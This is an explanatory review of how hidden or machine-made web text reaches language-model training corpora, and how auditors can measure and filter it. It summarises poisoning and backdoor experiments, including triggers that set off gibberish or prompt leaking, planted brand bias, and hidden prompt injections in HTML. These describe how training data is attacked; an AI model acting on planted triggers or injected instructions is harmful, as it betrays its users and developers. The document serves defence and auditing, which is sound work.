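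Graf and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. When they left the original comments on the pages, 7.2% of the pages passed the filters, compared with 5.5% when they planted their own text. They don't consider the difference significant. The filters rejected well over 90% of the pages in both cases, mostly for reasons unrelated to the comment, such as the page being in another language.

On a very short page, the same passage could tip the verdict either way.

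### Pages that a language model rewrites

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before they train on them, which might remove planted text. Graf and colleagues tested this with about 300 poisoned documents of each kind, all from pages that had passed the filters. They split each document into paragraphs and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each one in the style of Wikipedia. Some of the planted texts contained a trigger, a fixed string meant to set off a certain behaviour in the trained model.

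| Planted material | Share that survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Answer to a harmful question | 70.0% |
| Claim that one brand is better than another | 65.3% |
| Trigger attached to the harmful question | 6.7% |
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| Word-for-word repetition of an instruction | 1.0% |

Rewriting is therefore a decent defence against poison that depends on exact strings, but a poor one against poison that makes a claim, since about two thirds of the claims survived in the rewriting model's words. An auditor who searches the rewritten corpus for the wording of a website's hidden paragraph will probably miss it.

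### Text that visitors see and the crawler doesn't

Graf and colleagues also applied their method to programmatic advertising. An advertiser can get text onto thousands of sites without asking their owners, but these ads are browser-only text, so unlike comments they can't reach a corpus.

The team found more than a million advertising slots in the static HTML of 330,567 pages from Common Crawl. Of these, 92.9% were empty placeholders, 6.9% were fragments they could not classify, and the remaining 0.15% were image banners without sentences. The team found no text ads.

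They then loaded 10,000 of the pages in an automated browser. Most slots now filled, but 75.9% of the ad units sat in frames from another website. Browsers don't let the surrounding page read the contents of such frames, so a crawler that saves the page gets the frame's address but not its text. Another 5.6% put text directly into the page, but the team found nothing written by an advertiser there. About two thirds of that text was suggested topics that Google shows when no ad fills the slot, and the rest was stray script code. Programmatic ads therefore seem unable to poison even a corpus built from a rendered crawl, unless the crawler also saves the contents of the frames.

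The result doesn't cover advertising that a site's owner places directly, such as a sponsored article. That text can be in the HTML like any other article.

### Machine-made pages that have reached a real corpus

Some opponents of AI training have built tools that feed useless or wrong text to crawlers, and their output can be used for a test on the real web. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced pages from several of these tools. Nepenthes traps crawlers in an endless maze of linked pages filled with nonsense, generated by a program that picks each word based on the few words before it. Poison Foundation supplies fluent text and code with deliberate mistakes. The text is not strictly hidden, because anyone who opens one of the addresses can read the page. But the pages are meant for crawlers, and a person using the surrounding website normally has little reason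 to come across them.

The researchers searched Common Crawl's six crawls from January to June 2026 for eight addresses that Reddit users had disclosed as serving such text. The crawls had captured the output of three of them, in 564 distinct documents. One of the other five builds its text in the browser, so Common Crawl stored the page without it, just as it stores advertising slots without their ads.

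A page captured by Common Crawl may still be left out of a training corpus. FineWeb includes crawls up to June 2025, a period in which Common Crawl captured 53 pages of the Nepenthes maze. Two of those crawls contained 36 of the pages. The team searched FineWeb's documents from those two crawls, more than 443 million, and found one of the 36. Its capture time matched Common Crawl's record to the second, and FineWeb's language filter had classified its nonsense text as English with a confidence of 0.985.

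One page in 36 is close to the result of the team's own reconstruction of FineWeb's pipeline, which kept 3.0% of the maze pages in Common Crawl. With numbers this small, finding none or three would not have been very surprising either. The case still confirms that text no reader was meant to see can pass through every step of a real pipeline.

The reconstructed pipelines also show how much the answer depends on the corpus:

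| Text | FineWeb's pipeline | C4's pipeline | DCLM's pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain's prose | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages stored by Common Crawl | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Ordinary unfiltered pages from Common Crawl | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

Ordinary pages fail the filters more often partly because only 28.1% of them are in English, but the filters clearly weren't reacting to the mistakes. Three annotators read 158 of Poison Fountain's prose documents and found an error of fact, logic or programming in 110 of them (70%). Yet DCLM's quality classifier, applied directly to Poison Fountain's prose, rated 42.6% of the documents good enough to keep, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages. Such a classifier scores a text on whether it resembles good writing, so a hidden paragraph with a false claim in tidy prose would probably score well too.

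Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not train a model on any of this text, so their study ends at the corpus.

### What planted comments do to a model

Graf and colleagues measured the effect by training their own models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They trained each model on ordinary web text from Dolma 3, at 40 tokens per parameter, with a small share of planted text mixed in. The planted text favoured one of two competitors, such as one car maker over another. They used three pairs of competitors and wrote 60 questions with biased answers for each pair, using 40 for training and keeping 20 for testing.

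For each test question, they compared the probability the model gave to an answer favouring the attacker's choice with the probability it gave to the same answer with the two names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%, and a fully biased one 100%.

They tested each model twice, once after training on web text (the base model) and again after instruction tuning, a second and much smaller round of training on example requests and good answers that turns the model into something like a chatbot. The instruction-tuning examples contained no poison. The table shows the scores without poison and with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned.

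| Parameters | Base, clean | Base, poisoned | Tuned, clean | Tuned, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | 73.9% | 56.5% | 63.9% |
| 150 million | 53.2% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 60.6% |
| 260 million | 53.3% | 73.0% | 54.8% | 59.7% |
| 709 million | 52.1% | 72.9% | 53.5% | 54.4% |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | 71.5% | 51.3% | 54.0% |

The base models clearly absorbed the preference. In the largest one, the score rose 19 points, from 52.5% to 71.5%. After instruction tuning, the difference was 2.7 points, from 51.3% to 54.0%. The test had 20 questions for each of three pairs, so this difference amounts to one or two answers out of 60 and is hard to tell from chance. When the poison was cut a hundredfold, to 0.001% of tokens, the tuned model scored nearly the same, 53.6%, which also suggests that little of the effect remained.

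The poison rate did matter in the base models. At 0.001%, the score rose by 11.2 points in the 1.3-billion-parameter model but by only 3.0 in the 65-million-parameter one. The larger model trains on 20 times as many tokens, so at the same rate its training data contains about 520,000 poisoned tokens instead of 26,000, which may be why its score rose more.

These rates are shares of tokens, but the 0.13% inclusion probability is a share of pages, and a page with one planted comment is mostly clean text. If 0.13% of a corpus's documents each had one such comment and the average document had 800 words, about 0.006% of the words would be poison. That is between the experiment's two lower rates, 0.001% and 0.01%. Poisoning at those rates raised the 1.3-billion-parameter base model's score by 11.2 and 18.7 points, respectively.

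The format of the text also mattered. Most of the experiments used text formatted as a chat transcript, with user and assistant labels. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels, the base models became just as biased, but the 1.3-billion-parameter model showed no effect after instruction tuning (−0.3 points). Most hidden paragraphs on web pages would look more like the unlabelled version.

The experiment has clear limits. The largest model is very small by current standards, and the poison concerned only preferences between brands. The score compares the probabilities of prepared answers rather than evaluating the advice a chatbot writes when asked. The models also went through only one round of tuning, whereas commercial chatbots go through several.

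### Earlier experiments with planted text

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to poison a model's web-text training from the start and then test it as a chatbot. They trained models of about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, and then tuned the models in two rounds for helpfulness and safety.

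Three of their four attacks measurably changed the finished chatbots. One made the model print gibberish whenever a trigger appeared, another made it repeat its private instructions, and the third made it favour certain products or false facts without a trigger. The gibberish attack still worked when the team poisoned only 0.001% of the tokens. The fourth attack, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, no longer worked after safety tuning.

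The preference result from Zhang, Rando and colleagues is more worrying than Graf and colleagues', because the bias persisted through tuning in models several times larger. It isn't clear why. The two teams used different tuning data and different poisoned text, and Zhang and Rando's team formatted all of its poisoned text as chats, the format that lasted better in Graf and colleagues' tests.

The 2024 study assumed, but didn't demonstrate, that an attacker could control 0.1% of a training corpus. It argued that this was realistic because an attacker might be able to alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. That would be roughly 0.27% of the data. Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the institute's later corpus. A share of documents isn't the same as a share of the text, but an attacker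 now appears able to poison much less of the corpus through Wikipedia. The study's models also received only about 5% of a full training run, which may have made them easier or harder to poison.

Souly and colleagues then tested whether an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data. Larger models normally train on more text, so 0.1% of their data can be a very large amount. The researchers trained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data. Each poisoned document began as normal text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish. They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

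With 250 documents, the rise was over 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest model's, so the number of documents mattered far more than their percentage. The team also continued training an existing model of 6.9 billion parameters on text that switched from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training, though the effect faded slowly when training continued on clean text.

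*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports experiments with gibberish and language switching in which the models' sensitivity to poison depended on their size and on how far training had progressed. These results are a reason not to treat 250 as a fixed threshold for every model and every kind of poison.

The estimate of 190,000 attempts may also be too low because the comments were much shorter than the poisoned documents. The documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas Graf and colleagues' comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, 250 comments would not be enough. Matching the total of 420,000 tokens would take about 8,400 comments, and so attempts on more than six million pages. No one seems to have tested whether the number of documents or the amount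 of text matters. Hidden text can be as long as the poisoned documents without visitors noticing its length.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the gibberish behaviour survives the tuning that turns a model into a chatbot, or try more complicated behaviours in models trained from scratch. They also placed the documents directly in the training data, so the documents did not have to pass an extractor or a filter. They say they have not demonstrated an end-to-end attack.

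In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that a harmful behaviour planted in 0.1% of the training text could survive tuning on clean data in models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and did so more often in the larger ones. Graf and colleagues saw the opposite for brand preferences, which faded more in larger models.

One possible explanation is that tuning on ordinary conversations, which include comparisons and recommendations, can correct a general preference but rarely affects a behaviour tied to something unusual that the conversations never mention. If so, triggered behaviours may be the larger danger from hidden text, since tuning would partly remove planted opinions. Hu and colleagues also assumed that the poisoned documents were already in the corpus, so estimating the risk from web pages requires combining their result with the probability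 that such documents are included.

### A phrase that models learned from a scanning error

Text that no reader saw on a page has already turned up in commercial models by accident. One example is the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which had also appeared in 22 scientific papers by April 2025. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two articles from the 1950s in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*, which printed its text in two columns. When someone digitised the articles, the software read straight across the gap and joined "vegetative" at the end of a line in one column to "electron" in the next.

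According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, a Russian chemist flagged the phrase on a forum for criticism of published research in November 2022, and the software engineer Alexander Magazinov suggested that it came from a two-column article from 1959.

Snoswell and colleagues tested whether models had learned the phrase by giving several of them snippets of the original papers to complete. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", whereas the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. Later models, including GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, still had the error. The researchers compared what is known about each model's training data and concluded that the models most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl.

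The evidence for this route is circumstantial, because OpenAI has not published GPT-3's training data. The phrase also appeared in two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through a translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. GPT-3 might have learned it from those papers, or from pages that quoted them, instead of from scanned articles.

The case involves a scanned page, not hidden web text, and the error was unintentional. But the mechanism is similar, because a reader sees two sensible columns while the software extracts a phrase that isn't there. The case also shows that such an error can persist across generations of models.

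No similar case seems to be on record for text hidden in a web page, although this may be because such cases are hard to trace rather than because they are rare. Snoswell and colleagues could trace the phrase they studied because it was nonsense that almost nobody would write independently. A model that learned from a hidden paragraph that a supplement cures migraines would say so in ordinary words, and the claim might also have come from thousands of visible pages.

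## Do reviewers who look at rendered pages miss what the model reads?

A reviewer who opens web pages in a browser will miss most hidden text, because the browser doesn't display it. No study seems to have planted hidden text and counted how many reviewers notice it. The nearest evidence comes from Khodayari and colleagues, who judged only 8% of the surviving instructions in HTML elements to be visible. But auditors of training data don't always open pages. They inspect one of five things, and each gives a different view.

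| What the auditor inspects | Does it show the text the model reads? | Does it show whether a visitor could see that text? |
|---|---|---|
| Live page in a browser | Only the visible part, as it is today | Yes, as it is today |
| List of domains or URLs | No | No |
| Sample of extracted text | Yes | No |
| Search over a whole corpus | Yes, where the text matches the query | No |
| Raw HTML from the crawl | Yes, mixed with text that extractors drop | Partly, because separate stylesheets are missing |

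### Live pages and lists of sites

Some audits require the live website because the extracted text doesn't contain the information they need. For example, Zhang and colleagues cite a study of how websites treat AI crawlers, which found that more than 28% of the most actively maintained, critical sources in C4 became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024.

A browser also helps when the auditor already knows which passage to check. Khodayari and colleagues' reviewers knew because a program had found the suspicious phrases in the HTML. A reviewer who opened the same pages without knowing what to look for would often have seen nothing unusual.

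Reviewers who open only a site's home page can also get a poor idea of the thousands of articles that a crawler takes from the same site. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026), which compares automated crawlers with human browsing, cites research showing that a site's internal pages differ from its landing page in structure and in the outside services they load.

Lists of domains let an auditor cover an entire corpus quickly. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built tools for counting and searching and applied them to ten large corpora. They found that arxiv.org, a site for scientific papers, supplied more than 12% of RedPajama, while the largest domain in C4 supplied less than 0.05%. C4's hundred largest domains therefore make up less than 5% of it, so an auditor who checked only those would leave more than 95% of the corpus unchecked.

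A reviewer can use a list of domains to spot sites that should not be in a corpus, such as known sources of spam, but the list doesn't show what each page contains. If an intruder hides text on a hospital's website, the hospital's name still looks like a good reason to keep the page.

### Samples of extracted text

Penedo and colleagues read extracted text at two points while building FineWeb. They chose Trafilatura partly because, on visual inspection, its output contained less boilerplate and menu text than that of other tools. Later, they compared the documents that strict deduplication kept from a 2013 crawl with those it removed. The kept documents contained more advertisements, incoherent keyword lists and badly formatted text, which was consistent with the lower scores of a model trained on them. Both the boilerplate and the low-quality documents were common enough to show up in a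 small sample.

Careful readers can also find false statements that filters miss. Zhang and colleagues' annotators read text from Poison Fountain, the service that feeds deliberate mistakes to crawlers. One otherwise normal passage reported a baseball game between the Kansas City Royals and the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that does not exist. The three annotators reached a kappa of 0.92 on whether a document contained an error. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. The researchers then gave six language models the same instructions, and the models' kappa with the human labels was only 0.16 to 0.57. If these models replaced human readers, they would therefore miss errors, raise false alarms, or both.

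The annotators had advantages over an ordinary auditor. They knew the documents came from a poisoning service, and more than two thirds of the documents contained an error. Someone reading a normal corpus would see far fewer errors and would probably be less alert.

Reading extracted text also doesn't tell the auditor that a passage was hidden. Suppose a recipe page contains a hidden paragraph that praises one brand of pan. In the extracted text, it looks like the recommendations many cooks put in their recipes, so a reader has no reason to object. A reviewer with a browser sees a recipe that never mentions the pan and has no reason to object either. Only someone who compares the two versions can notice the extra paragraph.

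### Searches over a whole corpus

Search tools cover every document, so they avoid the limits of a sample. Elazar and colleagues' tools can return all the documents that contain a phrase, or count the most common ten-word sequences. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a search index for The Pile, DCLM's corpus and three Common Crawl crawls from early 2025. Its developers used it to look for test questions that had leaked into training data, and found that most of them appeared with their correct answers.

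Such a search works well when the auditor has the exact wording, as with a published test, but auditors rarely have the exact wording of poisoned text. Poison Fountain generates new text for every request, and its 14 captures in Common Crawl were all different documents. Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody could trace its text by matching content, so they relied on the crawl's records of visited addresses.

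Many of the largest search indexes only support exact matches. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) notes that one of them searches the 4.6 trillion tokens of training data for the model OLMo 2 in milliseconds, but that exact matching makes variations in wording much harder to find. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a tool that finds passages similar to a short query in more than a trillion tokens of FineWeb's educational subset. An auditor who suspects a campaign to promote a migraine supplement could use it to find many differently worded claims about the product.

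The results would still mix hidden and visible text. A thousand hits for the supplement might come from a thousand enthusiastic bloggers or from one attacker with access to a thousand sites. The auditor couldn't tell which from the matching passages alone and would have to go back to the pages.

Reviewers can count repeated phrases without knowing what to look for, and the counts can expose text that a template places on many pages. In C4, Elazar and colleagues found that one of the most common ten-word sequences was blog boilerplate beginning "You can follow any responses to this entry through". A hidden sentence copied unchanged onto a million pages would also stand out, but 250 copies would not.

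### Raw HTML

Raw HTML shows where a passage sits, so it can reveal containers that text extraction removes. For each match in the server responses, Khodayari and colleagues recorded the surrounding 1,000 characters and the type of element, comment or header that contained it. They prioritized passages with signs of concealment, such as `display: none` or a near-zero font size.

The team processed about 200 TiB of uncompressed data from half of one monthly crawl, and collecting it took 50 parallel workers about four weeks. They ruled out machine learning for detection because it would have taken too much computation, and used the Aho–Corasick algorithm instead. It searches for all the phrases in a single pass, so its running time grows with the amount of text but barely depends on the number of phrases.

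This audit detects only the phrases on its list, and it can't confirm that a separate stylesheet hid a passage. It also picks up text that no model will train on, since half of the instructions in the team's combined collection were in HTTP headers. Anyone auditing training data would have to check which matches remain after extraction.

### When the page has changed since the crawl

The live page can differ from the crawled one even if neither contains hidden text. The simplest reason is time.

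*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes split-view poisoning, an attack in which a dataset's maintainer and its users get different content from the same web address. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storing the images would cost too much or infringe copyright. The maintainer sees the images when compiling the list, and each user downloads them again later. An attacker who gains control of an address between those two moments can replace a harmless image with a harmful one.

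The attacker can do this by buying domains whose owners have let them expire. In 2023, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, for $60. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could already have controlled 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000, because the list had taken nearly a year to compile and some domains had expired. The researchers bought a few expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they sent only error messages.

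A corpus such as FineWeb avoids this form of the attack because it stores the text as it was at the time of the crawl. But a reviewer who opens the live page sees its current version, so they miss any text in the corpus that someone removed from the page after the crawl.

Malicious edits to Wikipedia are in plain view, but volunteers usually undo them within a few minutes. The edits can still reach training data because many corpora use the official copies of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia makes on the 1st and 20th of each month. Making a copy takes nearly a day, and the software goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could therefore predict to the minute when it would reach a given article and edit the article just before. The copy would keep the edit, and anyone who later checked the article in a browser would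 see the corrected version.

But most changes to web content aren't malicious. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded LAION-400M again in 2022, about three quarters of its 5.6 million domains hosted at least one image that had changed. They examined a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and found no sign of an attack. So a difference between the crawled page and the live page is weak evidence of poisoning on its own. About a third of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues looked for in HTML elements were gone within three months, and ordinary updates could explain many of these removals.

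Carlini and colleagues recommended that maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of each file, which is a short code that changes if the file changes. Six of the ten datasets they studied adopted this. Checking the hash confirms that the user has the same file as the maintainer, but it doesn't protect against hidden text that was there from the start. It also rejects files with harmless changes, such as a resized image.

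### When the server sends crawlers a different page

The other reason is cloaking, where a server deliberately shows different content to different visitors. *A Whole New World* (2025), a paper about cloaking aimed at AI agents, explains that the server can recognise visitors from details such as the name their software sends, their installed fonts and their screen size. Spammers have long used cloaking to show search engines a better page than people get, and phishing sites use it to show security scanners a harmless page.

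Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* that chatbots can repeat content that a website served to only one scraper. They set up 20 websites, each with ten facts that changed with the visitor. For example, one scraper might read that a person came from New York, and another that the same person came from Los Angeles. The researchers then asked 18 commercial chatbots about the sites and used the facts in the answers to infer which scraper had supplied the page. Some chatbots repeated facts that the sites had given only to search engines' scrapers.

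That experiment tested chatbots that look up pages while answering a question, so it provides no evidence about training. It also suggests a limit to cloaking. Many of the chatbots' scrapers identified themselves as ordinary browsers, and some switched between several browser identities, so a site that sorts visitors only by the name they give would send them the page meant for people.

Tools for cloaking against AI training crawlers are already available. Poison Fountain's developer publishes settings for common web servers that forward requests from AI crawlers to the service. The service returns text with deliberate mistakes, while human visitors get the normal page. Iocaine, another tool that Zhang and colleagues tested, sits in front of an existing website and answers crawlers with generated pages. Someone who reviewed such a site in a browser would see only its real articles.

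It isn't clear how many sites do this, or whether any such page has entered a corpus. The 564 documents that Zhang and colleagues found in Common Crawl came from addresses run by the tools' own developers, where a person can read the same kind of text as a crawler. They also checked one independent installation of Poison Fountain, and Common Crawl had no record of it. Other crawlers may have received more, but AI companies don't publish what their crawlers fetch, and Common Crawl can't capture a page that a site sends only to one company's crawler.

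Blocking is much more common, or at least better documented. Zhang and colleagues report that more than a million customers of the internet services company Cloudflare had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025. A blocked crawler usually gets an error message or a test to check that the visitor is human, so the reviewer approves an article that the model never received. Seiden and colleagues note that some blocking tools send a decoy page instead, which is a form of cloaking.

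Replacing the human reviewer with an automated browser doesn't fully solve this problem. *Beyond the Landing Page* cites evidence that common browser automation changes what websites serve. An automated audit might therefore examine a version of the page that neither the crawler nor a visitor received.

Hidden text, later changes to the page and cloaking all leave a passage in the extracted text that is missing from the live page. The archived HTML can help tell these causes apart if the auditor can also recover the page's original styles.

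| Why the passage is missing from the live page | Would it be visible in the archived page with its original styles? |
|---|---|
| The page's styles hide it | No |
| Someone removed it after the crawl | Yes, if it was visible at the time |
| The server sent it only to crawlers | Yes, unless the crawler's version also hid it |

### How many pages a reviewer would have to read

Even a reviewer who recognised every suspicious passage would rarely come across one by checking random pages. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about 8 per million. A reviewer would have to check about 124,000 random pages to expect one case, which is roughly a year of full-time work at a minute per page.

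If a share *p* of pages is affected, the chance that *n* random pages include none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. A sample of 124,000 pages, which would contain one affected page on average, still has a 37% chance of containing none. To lower that chance to 5%, the reviewer needs about 3/*p* pages.

| Target | Rate per million | Pages to expect one | Pages for a 95% chance of at least one |
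|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt injection anywhere in the server's response | 8 | 124,000 | 372,000 |
| A prompt injection in an HTML element | at most 2.7 | at least 366,000 | at least 1.1 million |
| One of 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of a billion | 0.25 | 4 million | 12 million |

The last row uses the number of documents that was enough to poison a model in the experiment by Souly and colleagues. Those documents would make up one in four million. Reading 12 million documents at a minute each would take one person nearly a century of full-time work.

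If a reviewer checks *n* random pages and finds nothing, the true share of affected pages could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence (the "rule of three"). A thousand clean pages therefore put the upper limit at about 0.3%, which is three million documents in a corpus of a billion.

The rule assumes that the reviewer draws pages independently and recognises every case. Ten pages from each of a hundred websites are not equivalent to a thousand independent pages, because hidden text clusters on particular sites. The injections in Common Crawl were on only 285 of 24.8 million hosts, about one in 87,000. If the reviewer can see only a fraction *d* of the cases, the limit becomes 3/(*nd*). For a browser review with *d* = 8%, a thousand clean pages rule out only a share above 3.75%.

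Random samples are much better at catching common problems. If 1% of the documents have a defect, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. This explains how Penedo and colleagues could notice advertisements and lists of keywords by eye. Harmless hidden text, such as labels for screen readers, is probably common enough to appear in a sample of a few hundred pages too, but reviewers would need to compare the extracted text with the rendered page to notice it.

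Software has to narrow the search for rare cases, as Khodayari and colleagues did with their list of phrases. Their reviewers therefore saw only pages that contained a phrase on the list.

### What browser review is good for

Much of the bad material on the web is visible on the page. Graf and colleagues' simulated attacker, for example, posts ordinary reader comments, and a site that sells fake medicines has to show its claims to its customers. A reviewer with a browser can catch this material and see context that extraction removes, such as a banner that identifies an article as satire or a "Myth:" label added by a stylesheet.

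Reviewers can also help remove hidden text they never see, because if a few pages show that a site is a scam, the corpus builder can exclude the whole domain. One host in Khodayari and colleagues' collection held 1,262 injections built on the same template, so a single exclusion could remove many of them. The method fails when an intruder has hidden text on a good site, because the reviewer correctly judges the site trustworthy and keeps the page.

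Reviewers can often miss hidden text without harm, because much of it is menus, answers that open on a click, and labels for blind visitors.

People are also needed to interpret what software finds. When Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of split-view poisoning in CC-3M, an older image dataset, their programs flagged three domains. On closer inspection, they found that one belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. The other two still belonged to their original owners, who had let the registration lapse and saved their images again in another form.

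## How can the difference be measured and reduced?

Nobody seems to have measured what share of a training corpus was invisible to visitors, but the tools exist. Verma and Yadav used an automated browser to save both the full HTML and the visible text of their test pages. Khodayari and colleagues wrote tests for whether a person can see a passage. An auditor could combine the two methods to compare a corpus with the pages it came from. A corpus builder could use the same tests to filter out hidden text.

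### A comparison audit

The auditor draws a random sample of documents from the finished corpus and follows these steps for each one:

1. Find the document's record in the WARC files, using its address and capture time, and take out the stored HTML.
2. Run the production extractor on that HTML, with the release and settings that built the corpus, and split the output into passages such as paragraphs and list items.
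3. Open the same HTML in an automated browser that has no connection to the live web, because the live page may have changed since the crawl. When the page requests a stylesheet, image or script, supply a saved copy.
4. Find each passage in the browser's tree of elements and test its size, colour, position and whatever lies on top of it. Mark it as visible, hidden or unknown. If the same words appear twice on the page, one visible copy is enough.
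5. For each hidden passage, note the site and the carrier, such as the `hidden` attribute or a stylesheet rule.

If *H* words are hidden, *V* are visible and *U* are unknown, the hidden share is between *H* / (*H* + *V* + *U*) and (*H* + *U*) / (*H* + *V* + *U*). The corpus builder can use the figures for each carrier to see which extraction rule would help most, and the figures for each site to check whether a few sites account for most of the hidden text.

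If each carrier on the example page holds a sixty-word paragraph instead of one sentence, Resiliparse's plain mode should extract six of the paragraphs, or 360 words. A visitor can't see four of those six, so the hidden share of the extracted text is 240/360, or 67%.

Pages on one site usually share a template, so the auditor has to adjust the sample size. With *m* pages from each site and a correlation of *ρ* between them, *n* pages provide about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. If *ρ* is 0.8, ten pages from each of 100 sites are equivalent to about 122 independent pages. Languages with little web text need their own samples because, as Graf and colleagues point out, an attacker can saturate that text more easily.

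The audit is feasible. Khodayari and colleagues gave each page 30 seconds to finish loading. At that rate, 100,000 pages take 833 hours of browser time, or about 17 hours with 50 pages open at once.

The auditor also needs to know how often the labels are wrong. Adding test pages with known hidden passages to the sample would show how many the software misses. A person could check 200 labels by hand, and if all of them were right, the error rate would probably be below 1.5%.

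### What goes wrong in replaying old pages

A browser that opens a stored page years later may draw something different from what visitors saw.

| Problem | Effect on the measured hidden share | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| A stylesheet is missing | Too low, because text that it hid appears | Save stylesheets during the crawl, or mark the page's text as unknown |
| An image is missing | Either way: white text loses its dark background photo, or text appears that an image used to cover | Mark text in that area as unknown |
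| Scripts no longer run | Either way | Compare the result with a run that has scripts switched off |
| The styles depend on the window's width | Too high if the auditor tests only one width | Test a phone and a desktop width, and count text as hidden only if both hide it |
| A section opens on a click | Too high if it counts as hidden | Report it separately if a control on the page opens it |
| Text is further down the page | Too high | Stretch the window to the page's full height |

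*The Silent Spill* (2026), a study of sensitive data in public collections of web addresses, used the last of these remedies. Its pipeline expands the browser window to the full height of each page before reading it.

Missing stylesheets are the most serious problem when auditing a Common Crawl corpus, because Common Crawl doesn't keep them. Without `site.css`, three of the four hidden paragraphs on the example page become visible, and the measured hidden share falls from 67% to 17%. An auditor can look for copies in the Internet Archive or on the live site, but either may be from a different date than the crawl.

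Future crawls could avoid this. *Toward Better Efficiency vs. Fidelity Tradeoffs in Web Archives* (2025) proposes reusing stored files across pages and across repeated crawls of the same page. It estimates that if 8.9% of page crawls use a browser, an archive can serve about 99% of the other pages without loss, compared with 55% without this reuse. But the archives it describes store more than HTML, so Common Crawl would first have to start collecting stylesheets and images.

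Even when a web archive has every file, its copy of a page can differ from the original. Archives edit a page's source so that the browser fetches files from the archive instead of the original servers. Zhu, Sun and Madhyastha (2026), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Errors in Serving Archived Web Pages*, report that these edits to scripts cause differences on many modern pages. An auditor can instead leave the page unedited and intercept the browser's requests. Goel, Zhu and colleagues (2024) did something similar in *Sprinter*, a paper about faster crawling, by recording servers' responses and replaying them to the browser.

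Even then, a script that puts the time or a random number into an address may request a file that nobody saved. The browser version also matters. When Goel and colleagues loaded the home pages of 1,000 popular sites in a five-year-old version of Chrome, it failed to fetch 16% of the files that the current version fetched. An audit of a corpus that goes back to 2013 has the opposite problem, because it loads old pages in a new browser. For example, Chromium stopped running scripts that a secure page loaded over an insecure connection around 2015.

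### What each defence catches

A corpus builder can keep hidden text out in several ways. The table shows how five of them handle the four hidden paragraphs on the example page and two kinds of text that the page doesn't contain.

| Defence | Hidden in its own markup | Class `sr-only` | Hidden by `site.css` | Moved off screen | Invisible characters | Remapped font |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop elements declared hidden | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
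| Check visibility in a browser | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Read the page from a picture | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Normalise characters | no | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Score each passage | only if it reads badly | only if it reads badly | only if it reads badly | only if it reads badly | possibly | possibly |

The first row follows the hidden-element check in the source code of *decruft*, the open-source extractor that searches inline styles, attributes and class names. The check matches only the exact class names `hidden`, `:hidden` and `invisible`, so it does not match `sr-only`. It adds almost no computation because decruft runs it in the same pass over the page as two other clean-up steps.

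The check would miss most of the hidden instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found, since at most 11% of them used the styles it looks for. It also deletes legitimate text, including FAQ answers that start collapsed and visible text marked `aria-hidden`. decruft limits the damage by keeping any element that encloses the main content. Without this exception, a page that starts invisible and fades in would lose its whole article. In debug mode, decruft logs each deletion with the reason and up to 80 characters of the text. A corpus builder could read a sample of this log before deciding whether to use the check.

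Checking visibility in a browser catches much more, but it requires the page's stylesheets and a lot of computation. With the contrast limit of 4.5 that Khodayari and colleagues used, it would also delete some readable grey captions. A corpus builder could choose a much lower limit, such as 1.5, which would still catch text in the same colour as its background.

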